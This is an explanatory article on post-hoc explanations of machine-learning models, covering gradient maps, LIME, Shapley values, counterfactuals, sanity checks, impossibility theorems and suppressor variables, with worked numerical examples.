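# Post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models, underspecification, and causal regularisation as a remedy

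## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what can it be wrong about?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes a description of a case, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, and returns a prediction. Some models are simple enough for people to read line by line, but others, especially neural networks, are too large for anyone to follow. A neural network chains together layers of simple calculations and can have billions of adjustable numbers. A doctor or a loan applicant may still want to know why such a model gave its answer.

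A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's predictions, produced after training by a separate method. Most often it is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) a number for its contribution to a prediction. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. About 71% reported using feature attributions, and between them they named 16 techniques.

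### Training, loss and regularisation

In supervised training, the computer learns from cases whose answers, called labels, people already know. The developer picks a family of functions and a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Squared error is a common loss for quantities, and cross-entropy is a common loss for categories. A learning algorithm then adjusts the function's parameters to make the average loss on the training cases as low as it can. Watson (2022) points out in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that the theory behind this procedure assumes all cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

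Held-out accuracy is a model's accuracy on data that developers set aside for testing, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It is weak evidence of how well the model will perform under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the training data.

Regularisation adds to the loss a penalty on some property of the model itself. In ridge regression, the standard example, the model is a weighted sum of the features and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights:

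$$\min_w\ \sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of case $i$, $x_i$ holds its features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two thermometers always agree, and the quantity to predict is twice their reading. Weights of 2 and 0 predict perfectly, and so do 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. The choice between these pairs therefore depends only on the penalty, which is 4, 4, 2 and 34 respectively. With a small $\lambda$, ridge regression gives weights close to 1 and 1. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, mention ridge regression because, without a penalty of this kind, credit can be split almost arbitrarily among correlated features. Causal regularisation replaces this penalty with one that is based on causal assumptions and discourages reliance on non-causal features.

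### How the main methods work

The simplest attribution for an image classifier is a gradient map, also known as a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. The map shows their absolute values, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

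Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as an estimate of how the output would change if that input went to zero. The two methods can rank features in opposite orders, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show with a model of two investments:

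$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

With \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second, the gradients are 1.05 and 10, while gradient-times-input gives \$105,000 and \$10,000. Both results are correct. The gradient shows where another dollar would earn most, and the product shows where the final capital came from.

Derivatives can also miss an input's influence altogether. In a toy network that Shrikumar and colleagues built, the output is 0.1 when both inputs are −1 and would be 0.5 if both were 0, but both gradients are zero because the unit that carries the signal is switched off at that point. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, and its attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at those two inputs. Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*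 (2026), it takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in a late layer of the network and averages each map's gradients into one weight. It then sums the maps with those weights and keeps only the positive part, which gives a blurry heat map of the regions that favour the class.

LIME needs no access to a model's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a small readable model, a local surrogate, to the large model's behaviour around one case:

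1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the large model's outputs from the presence or absence of at most $K$ parts. Its weights are the explanation.

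In symbols, the surrogate $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the large model, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ its list of present and absent parts, $\pi_x(z)$ the closeness to the original $x$, and $\Omega$ a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The choice of parts limits what LIME can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches will explain it.

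Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's profit among its members. Let $D$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest vary. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the formula gives feature $i$'s average contribution over all orderings.

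Take a risk score that adds 3 points per degree of fever and 2 per day of coughing, and suppose that the two features are independent, with averages of 1 degree and 4 days. The average score is 11. A patient with 3 degrees of fever and 5 days of coughing scores 19. Fever accounts for 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 of the 8 extra points and coughing for 2 × (5 − 4) = 2. This is the rule for linear models in Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*: weight times distance from the mean. Order makes no difference here. It does once the score also includes fever multiplied by days of coughing, which raises the average to 15 and the patient's score to 34:

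| Order | Fever adds | Coughing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 29 − 15 = 14 | 34 − 29 = 5 |
| Coughing first | 34 − 18 = 16 | 18 − 15 = 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 4 |

The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method estimates the values. They also proved that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, absent features get attributions of zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a smaller attribution. The proof takes $v$ as given, but when features are correlated, $v$ can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

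*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations that describe the nearest alternative case that would have received a different prediction, rather than giving scores. In an example from *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023), a model classes a patient as likely to have a stroke, but would have predicted "no stroke" if the patient's body-mass index (BMI) had been 27 instead of 33. The method searches for an input $x'$ that minimises $d(x,x') + d(f(x'),y_{\text{des}})$, the distance from the actual case plus the distance of the prediction from the desired one. Several different inputs may do this equally well.

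Concept-based methods explain models in terms of concepts that people use, rather than pixels or words. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) uses examples of a concept, supplied by the user, to measure how much that concept affects a model's predictions. Sparse autoencoders don't need such examples. They break a network's internal activity into many components, which researchers then try to interpret. Researchers have taken up concept-based methods faster than practitioners have. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 31% were about concept-based methods and 18% were about feature attribution.

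### Causes, confounders and a tag on an X-ray

Imagine a network that learns to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals, A and B. Pneumonia often appears as an opacity, a pale patch where a healthy lung would look dark. Each hospital also puts its own small tag in the corner of the film. Hospital A takes the region's most serious cases, so radiologists diagnose pneumonia on 40% of its films and 10% of B's. The network could therefore use the tag to help predict the diagnosis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites a real case from Zech and colleagues, whose network had picked up the word "portable" on X-rays, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs.

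Here the target, the variable to predict, is the radiologist's written diagnosis. A variable is a cause of the target if an intervention, which sets that variable from outside and leaves everything else to run its course, would change the target. A causal parent is a direct cause. The opacity is a causal parent of the diagnosis because the radiologist sees it and writes "pneumonia". The tag does not affect the diagnosis, but it is correlated with it because the hospital determines both the tag and the mix of patients. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause that links two variables that do not affect each other.

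Of the films that carry A's tag, 40% have a pneumonia diagnosis. If both hospitals supply equally many films and every film is given A's tag, the radiologists' diagnoses don't change, so the rate among films with A's tag becomes 25%, the average of the two hospitals. In the notation of causal inference, $P(Y\mid \text{tag}=A)=0.40$ but $P(Y\mid do(\text{tag}=A))=0.25$.

Each hospital is an environment, a setting with its own data distribution. A third hospital might use hospital A's tags but see mostly healthy people, and a network that had learned to rely on the tag would raise false alarms there. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

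If the target is the disease itself rather than the radiologist's note, the causal direction reverses, because pneumonia causes the opacity. The opacity is still an excellent clue, but a method that kept only the target's causal parents would discard it.

### The model, the data and the world

Suppose a heat map for this network highlights the tag. A reader might take it as a claim about the model (the score depends on those pixels), about the data (the tag is associated with pneumonia in these records) or about causes (changing the tag would change the diagnosis). Watson complains that everyone wants explanations to be faithful without saying to what. Here, faithfulness means how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, so it applies only to the claim about the model.

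That statement is the easiest to check in principle. Watson notes that when a model is fixed and anyone can query it, a researcher can change one input at a time and watch the output, with no hidden confounder. But Chen and colleagues stress that this intervenes on numbers in a computer, not on the things those numbers represent.

An explanation can describe the data correctly but misrepresent the model. Rudin believes this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the records, so race can help reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.

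An explanation can also be correct about the model but mislead a reader about the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. Marginal Shapley values, which fill in missing features without regard to the known ones, gave BMI exactly zero. This was correct for the model, but it would be wrong to conclude that BMI carried no information about death in those data. Conditional Shapley values, which fill in only values that are plausible given the known ones, gave BMI credit because it varies with features such as waist size. These conditional values would mislead a reader who wanted to know which inputs the model uses.

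Finally, an explanation can be right about both the model and the data but wrong about causes. If the network does read the tag, a heat map highlighting the tag is faithful, and the tag does predict pneumonia at hospitals A and B. But removing the tag would not cure anyone's pneumonia. The same problem applies to Freiesleben's stroke patient. The model might have given her a better prediction at a BMI of 27, but changing the BMI entered into the model doesn't show how losing weight would affect her body, or whether it would lower her risk of a stroke.

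### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would avoid the first of these errors by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. People restrict the form of these models in advance so that they can follow the calculation. Her best-known example comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which she and others applied to records from Broward County, Florida. It returned three rules, which predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and has similar rates of true and false positives on the same records.

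Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and if it agrees in 90% of cases, a user cannot tell whether the case at hand belongs to the other 10%. This argument applies most strongly to surrogates such as LIME's, which stand in for the model. A gradient is exactly right about the small changes it measures, but it is open to Rudin's other objection, that explanations leave out too much. She shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

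Rudin also argues that on tables of meaningful features, readable models usually predict almost as well as less readable ones, although many developers assume they must predict worse. She reports that in a project on power failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, while reading the models and correcting the data brought larger gains. She conjectures that the gap is small because finite data often allow a large Rashomon set, the set of models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. Having so many accurate models also creates a problem called underspecification, in which equally accurate models can behave differently on new data.

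Readability has limits too. Freiesleben notes that a linear model with thousands of features and interactions is hardly readable. A rule such as "if the film has A's tag, predict pneumonia" is clear but useless at a third hospital, though a doctor who read it would see the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues, Rudin among them, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but they concede that nobody knows how to build readable equivalents of many modern systems, including large language models, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

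## Does a post-hoc explanation describe the model correctly?

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. Edge detection, a standard image-processing technique, traces the sharp transitions in a photograph. It uses no network or training data, so its outline of a bird cannot explain why a network classed the picture as a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that heat maps from several popular explanation methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector. The paper introduced two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all.

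### Two randomisation tests

The first test removes what the network has learned by replacing its parameters with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They worked in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. After each stage they recomputed the heat map and compared it with the original, using measures such as the rank correlation between the pixels' scores and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

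In the second test, the team shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new images. If its heat maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps contain no information about how images relate to labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Guided Backpropagation's maps did change when the labels were shuffled, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

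Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when the team ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and a picture multiplied by random noise still looks like the picture. An analyst who looked only at the map could therefore mistake it for a sensible explanation, even if the network retained nothing from training.

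Adebayo and colleagues concluded only that if a saliency map stays the same when the model's parameters change, it is unsuitable for tasks that depend on those parameters, such as debugging. They described their tests as a step towards better evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

### Objections to the tests

In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already answered the team's earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They defended only integrated gradients. In a typical image of a handwritten digit, nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients must give those pixels a score of zero, whatever the network computes. The shared zeros push the correlation between two maps close to 1. When Sundararajan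 and Taly left those pixels out, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores, it fell to zero. They argued only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they agreed that people who see a picture rather than the numbers may miss the difference between maps. A later rerun on images and text, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to the parameters.

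A method can also fail a sanity check because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an untrained network responds to a handwritten digit because the image contains nothing else, while a trained network responds to it because it matters for the task. A good method should then give similar maps for both. To separate the two cases, they built tasks in which they knew what a correct map would look like. In one, each image showed an object from each of two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

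So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the parameters, at least on some tasks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accordingly treats a failed test as applying only to the combination of method, network and task that was tested. The failure still matters to anyone using that combination. On ordinary photographs of a single object, a Guided Backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so the map is poor evidence of what the network has learned.

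Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. The test rewards low similarity, and two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero. A method that returned random pixels would therefore get an excellent score. This may be part of the reason why gradient maps, which are noisy, do so well.

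Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers cannot use the lake, whether their parameters are learned or random. A faithful map therefore leaves the lake blank in both cases. In one network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, they randomised single layers and found that the class scores stayed correlated with the original ones. But this argument becomes weaker as the randomisation reaches the first layers, and Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed even when the entire network was random. Yona and Greenfeld's point about tasks is a better defence in that case.

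Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by replacing patches of each image with a blurred copy and checking whether the patches with the highest scores affected the prediction most. Guided Backpropagation, which had done badly on randomisation, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. This test has a weakness too, because the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. The methods rank in nearly opposite orders on the two tests, so neither test can serve as the definitive measure of faithfulness. A method that fails a randomisation test on a given task is a bad choice for that task, but passing is very weak evidence that a method is faithful.

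### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains many small regions, and testing each one separately will produce some positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It collects examples from heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods.

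A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from a language model's activity whether a film review is positive, it is tempting to conclude that the model has worked out the sentiment. The proposed remedy is to run the same probe on many random copies of the network. If $B$ random copies give scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the trained network scores $T_{\text{obs}}$, then

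$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which occurs when the trained network beats all of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for three tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. Much of that information is already present in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers. For predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the last layers of a small trained model, Pythia-160m, clearly beat the random ones, so training had added something. Doing better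 than guessing is therefore not enough to show what a network has learned to compute.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity $x$ at one layer as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Most coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any given word. Training makes the sum close to $x$ while keeping the number or the size of the non-zero coefficients small. Researchers then look at the texts for which a coefficient is large and give its direction a label, such as "legal terms". Because there are tens of thousands of directions, they leave much of the labelling to another language model, which writes a description and then uses it to predict where the coefficient will be active. The accuracy of those predictions is a common measure of how interpretable the directions are.

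Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. In many settings the trained and random models got similar interpretability scores, particularly at the larger sizes. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores were close to chance. The random networks therefore preserved structure that was already in the text. Many words are rare and have specific meanings, and a direction that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

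Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct words each direction responded to. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the random models they still responded to only one word or a few. They conclude that the usual scores do not capture this difference, and they explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

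Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, each of the four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

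They then turned to real language models. An autoencoder whose dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. On a test of whether changing a few coefficients can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about the city, it scored 0.73 against 0.72. But the constrained dictionary was still partly trained. Each direction needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so a direction of length 1 could still have a component of length 0.6 set freely by training. When the dictionary was completely frozen, the score on the Paris test dropped to about 0.6, and the share of variance that the autoencoder accounted for fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Training the dictionary therefore helps, but a half-random dictionary does almost as well as a trained one on the standard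 scores. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

Several incompatible explanations can also fit a network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a more basic problem, and random comparisons do not solve it. The paper's smallest example is a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common way to test an explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and check whether the output stays the same. "A alone produces the output" and "B alone produces the output" both pass this test. They are also equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation does not help. An analyst can rule out the first explanation by forcing A to 0 while the input is 1, because the output stays at 1. Forcing B to 0 rules out the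 second in the same way.

### The impossibility theorems

Feature attributions have a similar weakness, and it is possible to prove it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) did so in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for a group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. They asked what a user can infer about a model's behaviour from the attributions alone, and they made three assumptions:

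- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value (the output at the baseline for integrated gradients, the average prediction for SHAP).
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two simpler models, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.
- A rich class of models: the class includes functions that can bend near a particular case while keeping their values elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

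Under these assumptions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at certain common tasks. These tasks include predicting whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score, and finding out whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

A case with one feature shows why. Suppose that a lender's model scores applicants on their savings, in thousands of dollars, and that the baseline is zero savings. Consider two possible models:

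$$f(x)=2x \qquad\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & \text{if } x\le 4\\ 20-2x & \text{if } x>4\end{cases}$$

An applicant with \$5,000 gets 10 points from both models, and someone with no savings gets 0 from both. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 10 − 0 = 10 in each case. But another \$500 would raise the score to 11 under $f$ and lower it to 9 under $g$. Suppose the applicant uses any rule to decide from the attribution whether to save more. If the rule gives the right answer for $f$ with probability $p$, it gives the right answer for $g$ with probability $1-p$, because the attribution is the same and the right answers are opposite, so it can't be right more than half the time for both models.

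Linearity extends the argument to many features. If the score is the sum of a function of savings and a function of income, SHAP and integrated gradients give savings no credit for the income function. The attribution of savings is therefore still 10, and the two versions of the savings function remain indistinguishable. For SHAP, $f$ and $g$ must also have the same average prediction. A rich class allows this, since $g$ can have another bend far from this applicant that makes its average equal that of $f$.

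The same construction applies to spurious features. A function can be 0 at both the baseline and the applicant's value but rise steeply in between. The feature's attribution is then zero, as it would be if the model ignored the feature.

The theorems do not rule out every use of attributions. If the class contains only straight lines, an attribution of 10 at $x=5$ unambiguously means that the slope is 2. The theorems also do not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete, and it answers the question about very small changes exactly. Because the theorems concern guarantees over a whole class of models, attributions may still be informative about networks that people actually train, but the user needs some further reason to believe that a given network is not like $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that the user state the question precisely, after which it is often better to query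 the model directly. In the example, one extra query at $x=5.5$ answers the question. Questions about many features at once, or about large changes, take many more queries.

### When methods disagree

People who want to explain a model can usually choose from several methods, which often give different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about these disagreements and then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. They measured how far the methods agreed on the most important features, their order and the signs of their scores.

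These measures can give very different results. Suppose one method ranks income, age and debt, in that order, as the top three features of a loan decision, while another ranks debt, income and postcode. The lists share two of their three features, so feature agreement is 67%. No feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods often disagreed, and that practitioners tended to resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as preferring a familiar method.

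Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. This is why the gradient and gradient-times-input ranked the two investments in opposite orders, and why marginal and conditional Shapley values differ. A user who asks "which features mattered?" has not specified which quantity they want, so they get whichever one the chosen method measures.

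In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents said they chose an explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research supporting it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### Explanations between opposed parties

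This freedom of choice is a nuisance to an engineer debugging her own model, but it matters much more when the person supplying the explanation would benefit from a particular answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) discusses such situations. A bank that has refused a loan wants its decision to stand, and the applicant may want to challenge it, but the bank picks the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data.

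Imagine a score that adds 3 points for every \$10,000 of income and 2 points for every year at the current address. An applicant who earns \$30,000 and moved two years ago scores 13. The rule for linear models, weight times distance from the mean, gives different results for different comparison groups:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average years at address | Attribution of income | Attribution of address |
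|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | \$50,000 | 3 | −6 | −2 |
| Approved applicants | \$40,000 | 9 | −3 | −14 |

Both rows are correct. A bank that would rather not discuss years of residence, which count against recent immigrants, could report only the first row and tell the applicant that income was the main problem. The applicant would have no grounds for calling this false. Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide a feature the models use.

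Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency requirements when the parties' interests conflict. Their argument depends on who controls the explanation. A regulator with access to the model could choose the method and the comparison group in advance, or test directly, without an explanation, whether the score changes with years of residence.

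### Counterfactuals that no data support

Counterfactual explanations avoid some of this ambiguity, because anyone with access to the model can check them by entering the altered case. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) describe a related fault of these explanations in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. A model makes predictions even for combinations of input values that never occurred in its training data, and those predictions can be accidents of the fitting procedure. A search for the nearest case with a different prediction may well end at one of these combinations.

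For the stroke patient, the nearest input for which the model predicts "no stroke" might combine her age with a blood pressure and a cholesterol level that no patient in the records had together. The explanation is faithful, because the model does predict "no stroke" there. But no patient data support that prediction, so advice based on it would be worthless.

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model correctly places in the same class, and the prediction stays the same along the path. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket of "no stroke" predictions with no real patients in it fails this condition. The researchers examined the neighbourhoods of individual cases in several datasets and found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals, which most existing methods did not distinguish from justified ones. The condition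 is fairly weak, since the path may be long and may pass through regions without data. Checking it also requires access to the training data, which an applicant or a patient seldom has.

### Definitions first, or validation for a stated task?

Moshkovitz and colleagues trace many of these problems to researchers developing methods before defining what an explanation should achieve. Of the 617 papers in their literature survey, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, but only 11% formally defined the explanation's goal. These figures are approximate because they rely on a language model's answers, which agreed with the team's own judgement in 88% of 25 spot checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what they are explaining, to whom and for what purpose, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. LIME illustrates the problem with omitting these details,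 because its user must decide how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance from the original, and the method's purpose does not determine the right value.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider several objections, including that new methods can help practitioners now while theory takes years, and that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, with theory lagging behind. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since anyone could see whether predictions had improved, and that research on explanations has no such signal. This reply is persuasive for general claims of faithfulness, given how sharply the randomisation and blurring tests conflict. Still, a well-defined objective does not guarantee a useful result. Counterfactual explanations, which they cite as a model of such an objective, can meet it perfectly even when no data support them.

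Several of the critics also take a more modest position, that an imperfect method can be good enough for a particular job if someone has tested it on that job. In the survey, 26 of 34 respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, although people who had found them useful may have been more likely to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating properties such as stability or sparsity as hypotheses, and keeping them only if they predict success at a specific task. Yona and Greenfeld likewise propose testing which method works best on a given task, using artificial tasks whose correct answers are known.

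To run such a test for the X-ray network with the hospital tags, a developer could train some networks on films where the tag predicts the diagnosis and others on films where it does not. Swapping the tags and checking whether the predictions change would show which networks use them. The developer would then compare how often each heat-map method highlights the tag for networks that use it and for networks that don't. If a method reliably separates the two groups, there is some reason to trust it for finding tags on chest X-rays, even if it fails a randomisation test on photographs of birds. The result would not automatically extend to a different kind of cue, such as a slight difference in contrast between two scanners, which has no particular location for a heat map to highlight.

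## Does a correct explanation of a model say how the world works?

Even if a developer has tested an explanation in this way and knows that it is faithful, the explanation describes only the model. Some accurate models depend on a feature that has no connection with what they predict, and a faithful explanation of such a model gives that feature a high score.

### Features that help without predicting anything

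Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. A researcher wants to work out from two sensors which of two experimental conditions a person is in. Let $s$ be the brain signal that marks the condition, equal to 1 or −1, and let $d$ be interference from the heartbeat. The first sensor picks up both, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

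$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad y=s$$

The heartbeat is independent of the condition, so the second sensor alone predicts the condition no better than guessing. The first sensor alone is unreliable when the heartbeat is strong. But $x_1-x_2=s$, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

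Suppose a recording has $s=1$ and $d=-3$, where $d$ is zero on average. The sensors read −2 and −3, and the model's output is −2 + 3 = 1. For a linear model, each marginal Shapley value is the weight times the distance from the mean, which gives −2 for the first sensor and +3 for the second. These values describe exactly what the model computes, but a neuroscientist who took them as a finding about the brain would wrongly conclude that the second sensor had detected the condition and that the first had given evidence against it. Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem. If $d$ has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, they are about 0.39 and 0.61, so the second sensor still gets more credit even though it doesn't detect the condition.

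In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the best linear model gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. The informative sensor's correlation with the label is 0.83, the uninformative sensor's is 0.04, and the weighted sum's is 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

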